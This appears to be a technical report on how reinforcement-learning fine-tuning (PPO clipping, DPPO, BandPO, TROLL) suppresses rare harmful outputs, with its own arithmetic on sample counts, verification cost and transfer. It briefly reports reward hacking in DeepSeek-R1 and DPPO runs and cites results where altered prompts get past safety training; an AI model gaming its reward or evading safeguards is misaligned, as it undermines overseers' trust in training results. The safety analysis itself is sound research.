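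Mei and colleagues prove that this slow decline is a general property of the method. For any finite set of outputs with a single best one, the gap between the best possible reward and the policy's average reward is at most a constant divided by t. They also prove that, with a learning rate of at most one, the gap eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best outputs. With two outputs, the gap is pΔ, so p eventually stays above Δ/(6t). If Δ = 1, p takes at least about 170 million steps to reach 10⁻⁹ (own arithmetic).

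The proof uses the exact gradient, so this slow decline does not come from waiting for samples, and even an infinitely large batch would not remove it.

Sampled batches lead to the same average rate. One sighting among N completions changes the gap between the logits by about 2ηΔ/N, so the suppression factor is

```
F = exp(2ηΔ / N)  ≈  1 + 2ηΔ / N
```

Putting this into the waiting-time formula gives about N/(2ηΔq) completions, or 1/(2ηΔq) updates. The number of updates doesn't depend on the batch size, because doubling the batch doubles the number of sightings but halves the weight of each.

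Mei and colleagues use η = 0.4 in much of their analysis. With Δ = 1 and N = 512, F is then 1.0016, so the ratio after a sighting is 0.998. This is well above the floor of 0.8, so loosening the clip would change nothing. Reducing the output's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes about 4,400 sightings and 1.25 billion updates, which is 160 times as many updates as with F = 1.25. For one sighting to bring the ratio down to the floor, η would have to be about 57 (own arithmetic).

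The table compares what each change to training would do in the three situations (own arithmetic).

| What holds suppression back | Looser lower clipping bound | Larger batch | Higher learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping: nearly every batch contains a sighting, and the ratio stops at the floor | Fewer updates | No fewer updates | No effect |
| Sampling: few batches contain a sighting, but each one brings the ratio to the floor | Fewer updates and completions | Fewer updates, same number of completions | No effect |
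| Step size: the ratio stays well above the floor even after a sighting | No effect | Same number of updates, more completions | Fewer updates and completions |

The rows are less distinct in practice. A larger batch, for example, gives each occurrence of the rare output less weight, so step size can replace sampling as the limit. A higher learning rate also changes the policy's other answers, so developers cannot choose it just to suppress one rare output.

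The constants can be much worse when there are more than two outputs. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved toward the second-best output and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reviews a proof that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time, and explains that progress is slow when the best action's probability is close to zero. These delays matter less here because the model usually gives an acceptable answer from the start and only the harmful one is rare.

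Mei and colleagues also prove that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied, makes convergence exponential. This doesn't help with suppression, because the limiting policy gives every output some probability. With two outputs, the limit is p = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), where τ is the strength of the bonus. With Δ = 1 and τ = 0.05, p cannot fall below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For any p below one half, the bonus also slows the harmful logit's decline by pushing it up (own arithmetic).

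### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the settings that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models. The reinforcement learning stage used 256,000 episodes of one completion each, in batches of 512, for a total of 500 updates. The clipping range was ε = 0.2 and the sampling temperature was 1.

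If every update had contained a sighting and stopped at the floor, clipping would have allowed the output's probability to fall to 0.8⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹, of its starting value. Rare sampling makes the reduction far smaller. In the waiting-time model with F = 1.25, an output that starts at p = 10⁻³ ends near 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ after about 19 sightings. One that starts at 10⁻⁴ ends near 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, because the length of the run largely determines the final value. An output that starts at 10⁻⁶ has only a 23% chance of appearing at all, so training most likely never acts on it directly. Bringing that output to 10⁻⁹ would require a run about 15,600 times as long (own arithmetic).

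The actual value of F in this run is unknown. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight minibatches and made only one pass through the data, so clipping could not hold the probabilities of a harmful completion's tokens at the floor.

They also used the Adam optimizer, which complicates the argument about the weight 1/N. Adam divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size. This division would cancel the factor 1/N if a parameter received a gradient only from the harmful completion. With Adam's settings in this run, one isolated gradient would move the parameter by a total of about six times the learning rate, however small the gradient was (own arithmetic). But ordinary answers also contribute gradients to most of the same parameters, and for those parameters the single harmful completion remains a small part of the average.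 The published settings are therefore not enough to calculate F.

A sampled catastrophic output may also fail to receive a negative advantage. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking outputs for the training data. A reward model trained on those rankings might give a good score to a harmful answer that does what the user asked. This could be one reason even common faults persisted. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, a much smaller reduction than 500 clipped updates would permit. The test used different prompts from the training, so it doesn't directly measure F.

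### Recent runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which clipping could not limit suppression. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first of two reinforcement learning stages, which put the lower bound on the probability ratio, 1 − ε, at −9. The ratio is never negative, so it could not reach that bound. DeepSeek reports that a lower ε can remove the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

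The second stage had 1,700 steps and kept most of the earlier settings. Only the last 400 steps used preference-based rewards, which included the output of a safety reward model. If the batch size was still 512, those 400 steps used 204,800 completions. A harmful output with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per completion then had about a 19% chance of appearing at least once, regardless of how much the resulting update could have lowered its probability (own arithmetic).

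Even 19% is probably too high, because DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 in this stage. Dividing the logits by 0.7 makes rare tokens rarer. If a harmful answer depends on a single token with probability 10⁻⁶ and another token has nearly all the rest, the training sampler produces the harmful token with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The chance that it appears at least once in the 400 steps falls to about 0.05% (own arithmetic). A user who samples at temperature one would still get the token once in a million times.

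More training would not be a simple solution either. DeepSeek kept this phase short because it found that more steps with the preference-based reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. The company's earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million completions, but its rewards graded only the correctness and format of answers. An output with p = 10⁻⁶ would have appeared about five times on average in that run, but the rewards would not have penalized it for being harmful. Those completions therefore do not count toward M, which includes only completions that the scoring rule checks for harm.

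Two research runs are of similar size. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model to use a search tool over 500 rounds of 1,280 completions each. It made four passes over each batch, so clipping had more opportunity to act than in InstructGPT's single pass. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a different way of limiting policy changes, ran for 300 rounds with almost the same batch layout as InstructGPT (512 responses in eight minibatches, with one pass). Neither run was meant to suppress a rare harmful output. The table shows the probability that such an output would have appeared at least once, assuming that p stayed constant until the first appearance and that sampling used a temperature of one (own arithmetic).

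| Run | Completions | Chance of a sighting at p = 10⁻⁵ | At p = 10⁻⁶ | At p = 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 256,000 | 92% | 23% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last 400 steps | 204,800 | 87% | 19% | 0.02% |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 99.8% | 47% | 0.06% |
| *EPIC* | 153,600 | 78% | 14% | 0.02% |

A larger batch may not help much if safety is only a small part of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, gives a global batch size of 8,192 and lists safety as one of about fifteen areas trained together. If the batch size counts completions and the areas had equal shares, a batch would contain about 550 safety completions, close to InstructGPT's entire batch (own arithmetic). The report notes that adding more areas leaves each with fewer samples per batch and dilutes its learning signal.

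### The cost of checking

A developer cannot observe p directly, so it takes further sampling to find out whether training has reached the target. The simplest test is to draw n completions from the finished model and look for a harmful one. If p were exactly q, all n would be harmless with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)  ≈  3 / q
```

After 3/q clean completions, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below q, meaning that a model with p at or above q would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A target of 10⁻⁶ requires 3 million clean completions, and a target of 10⁻⁹ requires 3 billion. 99% confidence requires 4.6/q clean completions. If the test allows one harmful completion, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/q completions (own arithmetic).

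Completions from training can't replace this test. In the waiting-time model, p reaches q at the last sighting, so none of the completions drawn up to that point come from the policy being tested. Further updates would keep changing that policy. The test therefore adds about 3/q completions to the 4/q that suppression takes at the clipping floor. A larger F would not reduce the number of completions the test needs. If F were 1,000, the reduction from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would take a million completions, and confirming it would still take 3 billion.

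*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, the number of events in n samples is almost always zero, so the result cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. To measure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, Wu and Hilton drew 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each combination of three models and eight types of input. This was feasible because the models had at most four layers and each sample needed only one predicted token. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would still occur only about four times in 2³² samples, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly half the estimated probability (own arithmetic).

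The test also needs a classifier that reliably recognizes harm. If the classifier misses half of all harmful completions, the developer needs 6/q clean samples instead of 3/q, and training with the same classifier takes twice as long because half of the harmful completions sampled have no effect. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless completion in 10,000 would also flag 300,000 of the 3 billion completions, and the developer would have to show that every one was harmless before calling the sample clean (own arithmetic).

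## Relaxing the ratio bound for rare outputs

If each sighting divided p by 10 instead of 1.25, lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would take about 110 million completions instead of 4 billion. When training reuses its samples, clipping hinders such large steps because it limits the fraction of its probability that a token can lose. Several newer methods instead limit the absolute amount of probability that moves, which hardly restricts changes to a rare token.

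### Ratios and divergences

One of the simplest divergences between two probability distributions is total variation, which adds up the changes in all the tokens' probabilities and halves the sum, because whatever one token loses the others gain:

```
TV = ½ · Σ_v | π_old(v) − π_new(v) |
```

Reducing a token's probability from 10⁻⁴ to zero changes the distribution by a total variation distance of 10⁻⁴, if all the other tokens gain probability. That is 1/2000 of a total variation limit of 0.2. A ratio floor of 0.8 lets the same token lose only 2 × 10⁻⁵ in probability (own arithmetic).

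KL divergence can also serve as the limit. Its binary form treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. If "old" and "new" are the sampled token's probabilities before and after the change, then

```
KL = old · ln(old / new)  +  (1 − old) · ln( (1 − old) / (1 − new) )
```

Dividing a probability of 10⁻⁴ by a million makes the first term 10⁻⁴ × 13.8, and the second is about −10⁻⁴, so the total is about 0.0013. The total is small because the logarithm grows slowly and the old probability multiplies it.

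Qi and colleagues explain that if tokens come from the old policy, the average of |r − 1|, where r is the ratio, is exactly twice the total variation. A rare token can have an extreme ratio without affecting this average much, because the policy seldom samples it. PPO applies the same limit to every sampled token individually, regardless of how little the token contributes to the average.

The paper illustrates the problem with two changes, one to a rare token and one to a common token. The table adds the millionfold reduction, and its divergences and last row are this report's own calculations.

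| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Binary KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |

With ε = 0.2, the change to the common token, from 0.99 to 0.80, is just inside PPO's range, but the two changes to the rare token are far outside it. A KL limit of 0.05 excludes only the change to the common token. A total variation limit of 0.15 does the same, but a limit of 0.2 allows all three changes.

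### The DPPO mask

Qi and colleagues turn this into a training method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). It multiplies each sampled token's term in the objective by a mask M, which is either one or zero:

```
L = average over sampled tokens of  M · r · A

M = 0   if A > 0, r > 1 and D > δ
M = 0   if A < 0, r < 1 and D > δ
M = 1   otherwise
```

D is the divergence between the policy that generated the sample and the policy being trained, and δ is its limit. As in PPO, a token loses its gradient only if its probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. Replacing D with |r − 1| gives PPO's rule.

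Computing D over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the main version of DPPO uses the binary approximation. For total variation, this is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that this version is equivalent to clipping the ratio to the range 1 ± δ/p_old, where p_old is the token's old probability. If p_old is below δ, the lower bound is negative, and since a ratio can't be negative, that bound never takes effect.

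The table gives the largest suppression factor each rule allows before it removes the gradient (own arithmetic). The δ values are those Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger experiments.

| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.2 | DPPO, binary KL, δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | no limit | 3.2 |
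| 0.01 | 1.25 | no limit | 400 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 | no limit | more than 10²¹⁷ |

DPPO also avoids the earlier problem with mismatched software, in which PPO removed a harmful token's gradient before the first step. The two programs' probabilities for that token, 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁶, differ by only 3 × 10⁻⁶, far below any of DPPO's limits. The usual remedy is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software, but when Qi and colleagues measured divergence from the recomputed probabilities, a previously stable run collapsed.

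A second version of DPPO tracks the 20 most probable tokens as well as the sampled one. This makes D more accurate, but a rare token's gradient then depends on changes in the probabilities of common tokens. Suppose a model opens its refusals with one of two words, and training on other samples shifts their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence is now about 0.12 (own arithmetic). If a harmful token at the same position has a ratio even slightly below one, the mask removes its gradient.

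*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test of the token's ratio with a prediction of whether the next step would increase D. In this example, lowering the harmful token's probability mostly raises that of the more common opening word, which reduces D, so the mask keeps the gradient. If the two words' probabilities had instead moved from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, the same update would increase D, and the mask would block it even if the harmful token had become more probable (own arithmetic). The binary version seems better suited to rare outputs because it depends only on the sampled token.

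### Relaxing one side or both

Separately from DPPO, Qi and colleagues tested how clipping affects rare tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with GRPO and removed the clip for tokens whose old probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model learned substantially faster than with ordinary clipping. Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping affected had probabilities below about 0.15.

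They then kept the threshold at 0.1 and removed only one bound at a time:

| Bound removed for tokens below 0.1 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Upper only | The policy stayed varied but learned little faster |
| Lower only | Learning was much faster at first, but performance later dropped |
| Both | Learning was fast and stable, the best result of the three |

Removing the lower bound would let a harmful token lose more than a fifth of its probability. Qi and colleagues attribute the later drop to entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few outputs and stops trying others. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this explanation by showing that clipping at the lower bound tends to make a policy more varied, while clipping at the upper bound tends to make it less varied. With only the lower bound removed, a rare token in a wrong answer could lose almost all of its probability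 in one update, while a rare token in a correct answer could still gain only 28% before clipping removed its gradient.

This change applied to all training on mathematics, where wrong answers are common and often contain useful tokens. In a different model, Qi and colleagues found that the tokens that most often lost their gradient at the lower bound included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "However" and "Wait". To suppress a catastrophic output, a developer could remove the lower bound only for completions that a classifier has flagged as harmful. That would affect far fewer tokens and might avoid the collapse, but none of these experiments tried it.

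### Why negative updates can cause collapse

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports keeping some limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. In each round, they used eight answers to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. Training without a mask or clip collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are very low. DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy.

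To find the cause of the collapse, the researchers returned to the unrestricted method and added the smallest mask that kept it stable. The mask blocked an update only if the answer had a negative advantage and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. A mask that allowed drops of up to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. Updates beyond the 0.5 limit made up at most 0.5% of the total. Blocking them prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that they caused it, but the result comes from one small model and one set of problems.

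A token can lose more than 0.5 of probability only if it started with more than that, so a harmful token at 10⁻⁴ can never cause such an update at its own position. When a common token loses 0.5, that probability moves to other tokens at a position where the model was previously confident, and some of those tokens may make no sense there. Removing a rare token adds only 10⁻⁴ to all the others combined. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability can damage what it has learned, but they don't test this explanation directly.

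The distinction also matters within a single harmful completion. In the earlier example, one rare gateway token leads to 99 more tokens, most of them likely, and GRPO gives all 100 the same negative advantage. Removing the lower bound for all 100 would let training reduce the probability of many ordinary words as well as the gateway. DPPO puts almost no limit on reducing the gateway's probability, but it stops pushing down a token that started at 0.9 once it reaches 0.7 under the total variation limit, or about 0.78 under the KL limit (own arithmetic). This selectivity is close to what suppression requires, because lowering the later tokens often only moves probability to paraphrases.

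However, a small divergence at one position doesn't guarantee a small change to the network. Dividing a token's probability by a million requires its logit to fall by about 13.8 relative to the others, and the parameters that produce this drop also affect other texts. DPPO checks only the tokens in the current batch, so it wouldn't detect damage to answers on other prompts.

### BandPO and TROLL

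BandPO, by Li and colleagues, keeps PPO's clipped objective but calculates the bounds from each token's old probability. The bounds are the lowest and highest ratios the token can have without a chosen divergence exceeding a limit δ. With total variation, the lower bound is 1 − δ/old, as in DPPO. With KL, there is no simple formula, so BandPO finds the bounds numerically. The KL calculation reduces to the same binary KL that DPPO uses, so with the same δ both methods remove a harmful token's gradient at the same point (own derivation).

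Li and colleagues tested BandPO on math competition problems, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy was 17.6% with ordinary GRPO, 20.5% with a higher upper bound and 22.0% with BandPO at δ = 0.05. A tighter limit (δ = 0.03) and a looser one (δ = 0.10) both gave about 20.4%. Accuracy also fell to 20.5% when they kept δ = 0.05 but loosened the bound for likely tokens. This fits the finding that likely tokens need the tighter limit, although they didn't test the lower bound separately.

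*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with a projection. If the new distribution at some position is too far from the old one, the training program instead uses the closest distribution within the limit in the objective. This distribution is a blend of the old and new ones, and a separate term pulls the model toward it. Unlike clipping, the projection doesn't discard the gradient of a token outside the limit.

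TROLL also measures KL in the opposite direction, from the new distribution to the old one. In this direction, removing a token completely gives a finite KL of −ln(1 − old), which is about 10⁻⁴ for a token of probability 10⁻⁴. A limit of 0.05 would allow any token with probability below about 0.049 to be removed completely (own arithmetic). To save memory, TROLL keeps at most the 64 most probable tokens at each position but always adds the sampled token, so a sampled harmful token stays in the calculation.

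TROLL raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO from 64.0% to 69.1% on held-out mathematics problems. On programming tasks, the gains were 7 to 18 percentage points. Raising the KL limit reduced final performance, while lowering it only slowed learning.

Two other methods replace the sudden loss of the gradient with a gradual change. Dwyer and colleagues mix the new probability with the old one before computing the ratio, which scales the usual gradient by a constant and never sets it to zero. Yao and colleagues weaken the gradient in proportion to the amount of probability moved. With a limit of 0.2, reducing a token's probability from 10⁻⁴ to zero would weaken the gradient by only 0.05% (own arithmetic).

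### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments measured rare harmful outputs. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, with some from programming and general reasoning, and these tasks are scored by the share of correct answers. Qi and colleagues also trained two models on preference data, one on feedback from an AI model and the other on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. DPPO increased the reward faster than GRPO in both cases, but the reward was an average score from a learned reward model. That average would not change noticeably if p fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

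In a further preference run, DPPO's reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, compared with 37 and 45 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons at step 150 and GRPO won 77.1%, after a correction for length. Later versions scored lower on this test despite their higher reward. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, which can start sooner with a method that raises reward faster.

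### The gain when sightings are rare

Removing the floor lets F rise, but it doesn't make F large by itself, because the factor r in the gradient weakens the push as the token's probability falls. If the first gradient step lowers the logarithm of the probability by a small amount s, and training takes k such steps on the same completion, then approximately

```
F = 1 + s · k
```

Reaching F = 1.25 requires s · k = 0.25. Reaching F = 2 requires four times that, and F = 1,000 about 4,000 times. If training takes eight steps on a completion and reaches PPO's floor after two, removing the floor raises F from 1.25 to about 2. That would reduce the 4 billion completions to about 1 billion (own arithmetic, ignoring momentum and effects from other samples). If each completion contributes to only one step, loosening the bound has no effect unless the ratio has already moved before that step.

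Even an unlimited F has an effect only after the output is sampled, and an output with probability 10⁻⁶ has a 23% chance of being sampled in a run the size of InstructGPT's. If sampling it once removed it completely, its average probability across many such runs would fall by 23%. With F = 1.25, the average would fall by about 5%.

The gain is larger for outputs that appear several times. In a run of this size, an output that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁴ ends near 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with F = 1.25, and would end near 4 × 10⁻⁷ with F = 10 (own arithmetic). A looser lower bound is therefore most useful for outputs that are rare in each batch but appear several times over the run.

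A larger F also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless completion in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, about 99% of the flagged completions are harmless. With F = 1.25, a wrong flag reduces the probability of a rare but useful token by a fifth. With F = 1,000, the token almost disappears, and training then seldom samples it again, so its probability has little chance to recover. At one wrong flag per 10,000 harmless completions, a run of 256,000 completions would produce about 26 false flags (own arithmetic), few enough for people to check every flagged completion before an unclipped update uses it.

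## Suppression of outputs that are never sampled

The estimate of 4 billion completions assumes that p stays constant between sightings. In a real network, p can change when other outputs gain probability or when updates to similar outputs generalize, and either effect can lower or raise it.

### Gains by acceptable answers

Suppose that training raises the probability of a good opening token from 0.9 to 0.999. The ratio is 1.11, below PPO's upper bound of 1.2, so clipping does not limit the increase. The combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If a harmful token keeps its share of that remainder, its probability falls a hundredfold without the token ever being sampled. If the probability fell only when the token was sampled, and each time to the clipping floor of 0.8 times its previous value, the same reduction would take 21 samples (own arithmetic).

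However, a rare token doesn't always keep its share of the remaining probability. In the simple softmax step, rewarding one token lowers a common rival's logit much more than a rare token's. If a single rival holds nearly all of the remaining 0.1 and the harmful token has probability 10⁻⁶, the rival's probability falls a hundredfold but the harmful token's falls only about 9.5-fold. If the remainder is instead spread over many rare tokens, the harmful token's probability also falls a hundredfold (own arithmetic).

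The effect also depends on one answer gaining most of the probability. Many prompts have several acceptable openings with similar rewards. If ten of them together have a probability of 0.999999, training can shift probability among the ten while the harmful token stays at 10⁻⁶.

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems and tracked the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. Under GRPO, the gap in probability between the most likely token and the others grew. Training only on correct answers strengthened this trend, while training only on wrong answers slowed it but did not stop it.

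Peng and colleagues treat this concentration as a fault, because a model that always follows the same path finds fewer solutions. Remedies can weaken the suppression of unsampled outputs. In the paper's toy problem, six sequences of three actions earn a reward. GRPO settled on one of the six. With an entropy bonus, the policy found all six but gave so much probability to unrewarded actions that its accuracy was only 0.48. Peng and colleagues' method spreads the reward only among the most likely tokens, and it kept all six sequences with an accuracy of 1.00. Such a method seems less likely to weaken suppression, since it gives no direct support to low-ranked tokens.

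Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured how fine-tuning changes the probabilities of texts it doesn't train on. They fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred answers to 5,000 prompts. Every 25 updates, they computed the probabilities of other texts as answers to 500 of those prompts. Random strings of words became less probable throughout training. Rejected answers and paraphrases of the preferred answers became slightly more probable at first and later declined. A harmful answer in fluent English may therefore also become more probable early in fine-tuning.

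### Transfer through shared parameters

The early rise occurs because similar texts depend on many of the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of one small gradient step into three factors, here with S for the softmax factor:

```
change in log π(y | x_o)  ≈  −η · S(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)
```

The formula gives the change on another prompt, x_o, when training uses the output y_u on prompt x_u. G is the training example's push on its own logits. K measures how strongly a change in those logits affects the logits on x_o, and is near zero for unrelated texts. S converts the resulting logits into probabilities that sum to one. If G pushes a harmful output down and K is large, similar harmful outputs on other prompts also become less likely.

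Without such transfer, a more varied harmful set takes more completions to suppress. Suppose the set has m equally likely variants and training must suppress each one separately. Each variant starts at probability p₀/m and has to reach q/m. The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the target probability, so the number of completions rises by a factor of m. For 100 variants, the 4 billion completions become about 400 billion.

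Even if the suppression factor were so large that sampling a variant once eliminated it, training would have to sample 99.9% of the variants to reduce their total probability a thousandfold. With 1,000 variants and p₀ = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 6.9 billion completions, compared with a million if sampling any one variant eliminated them all (own arithmetic).

A small amount of transfer makes a large difference. Let t be the fall in an unsampled variant's log-probability, divided by the fall in the sampled variant's. Each sighting then also acts on the m − 1 other variants, and the set behaves as if it had fewer members:

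```
effective number of variants  =  m / ( 1 + t · (m − 1) )
```

| Variants m | No transfer | t = 0.01 | t = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/t, however many wordings there are (own arithmetic).

Suppressing a rare fault through transfer from a common one is more demanding. If training divides the probability of the common fault by R, it divides that of the rare fault by R^t, where t is the strength of transfer. With R = 10,000, the rare fault becomes only 2.5 times less likely at t = 0.1 and 100 times less likely at t = 0.5. Making it 1,000 times less likely requires t = 0.75 (own arithmetic). As the common fault disappears, training also samples it less often, which leaves less to transfer from.

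There is good evidence that suppressing one wording of an answer also suppresses other wordings. Ren and Sutherland also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and widens the gap between their probabilities. The probabilities of the rejected answers fell fastest. Paraphrases of the rejected answers, written by ChatGPT and not used in training, also became less likely, and their probabilities fell faster than those of paraphrases of the preferred answers. This difference in speed is the evidence for transfer, because DPO lowered the probability of almost every text they tracked.

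### Transfer to other prompts

Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts and tested on held-out prompts from the same sources. Their method, which seeks out low-reward outputs, balanced average reward against bad outputs better in these tests than ordinary reinforcement learning did, so some of the suppression carried over to new prompts. The larger of the two tests used 50,000 completions, too few to confirm a bad-output probability below about 6 × 10⁻⁵ even if none were bad (own arithmetic).

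Refusals may transfer especially easily because they are so uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as a narrow set of responses that depend on little more than a coarse signal that the prompt is harmful. If so, a model doesn't have to learn a separate refusal for each request, but the training won't carry over to harmful requests that don't trigger the signal. The paper also suggests that later fine-tuning may easily overwrite refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) similarly finds that refusal training works on openly malicious requests but tends to fail when a user hides the intent in an innocent-looking question.

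Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) measured this gap in *Mission Impossible* by comparing a fine-tuned model's harmful answers before and after DPO. They tested the model on direct requests and on ten types of altered prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

| Test set | Direct requests, before and after | Average over all prompt types, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench (100 requests) | 6% and 0% | 40% and 28% |
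| HarmBench | 32% and 28% | 44% and 42% |

On AdvBench, the behaviour fell to 0% on direct requests but remained common elsewhere. Even on direct requests, p may not have been close to zero, because the test always took the most probable next token and so could miss a harmful answer that ordinary sampling would produce fairly often.

Safety training can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and all four scored poorly on safety. Training them directly on agent safety produced a large improvement, 84% of which remained after a later round of training for helpfulness. This suggests that suppression can last in situations that training covers, but not that it extends to situations that training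 leaves out.

Training on harmless data can even make unsafe outputs more likely. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), training on ordinary instruction data with no safety content raised the unsafe rate of Qwen3-14B from 40.75% to 44.85%. With data that included safety discussions, the rate was 41.85%. These are small changes in a common behaviour, and we don't know whether the same proportions would hold for an output with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

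Fine-tuning a model on bad outputs labelled as bad doesn't make it less likely to produce them. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with explicit warnings against it. The models then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. This kind of fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever text it trains on, so the result isn't evidence against penalties with a negative advantage. The evidence on penalties is more favourable. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO and found that the half lowering the probability of rejected answers had no clear effect on familiar tasks but influenced unfamiliar ones later in training.

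The most direct test of the constant-p assumption is the toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They limited a small model, DistilGPT2, to a single prompt and two output tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. That probability fell and then levelled off, as described earlier, even though the network could transfer suppression from one word to another and no KL penalty held the probability up. Indirect effects were evidently too weak to keep the decline going, at least in one small model over one short run.

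### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one output raises the total probability of the others. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that when training pushes down one output, the most likely of the others always gains probability. If the distribution is sharply peaked, nearly all the remaining outputs lose probability as well. This squeezing effect, as Ren and Sutherland call it, is strongest when the penalized output was already unlikely.

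This happens because the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost to its logit. The table repeats the earlier three-token example with a step ten times as large (η = 1, advantage −1) and adds a second harmful token that the policy doesn't sample (own arithmetic).

| Token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Less common | 0.099 | 0.047 |
| Harmful, sampled | 0.001 | 0.00016 |
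| Harmful, not sampled | 0.000001 | 0.00000043 |

The common token's probability rises by 0.053, but less than 0.001 of that comes from the penalized token. Almost all of the gain comes from the less common token, which loses half its probability even though it was not penalized.

This can help suppress rare harmful outputs. The unsampled harmful token loses 57% of its probability, which corresponds to a transfer of t = 0.46, even though the calculation gives every position its own logits. If a harmful answer can begin with any of ten equally likely rare tokens at the same position, the ten count as about two variants, which reduces the earlier estimate of 310 sightings for a thousandfold reduction to about 60 (own arithmetic).

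The benefit depends on the most likely token being safe. If p is 10⁻⁶ because every prompt has the same tiny chance of producing a harmful answer, the most likely continuation is almost certainly acceptable. But p can also be 10⁻⁶ because one prompt in a million nearly always produces a harmful answer. On that prompt, penalizing an unusual wording of the harmful answer moves probability to its usual wording.

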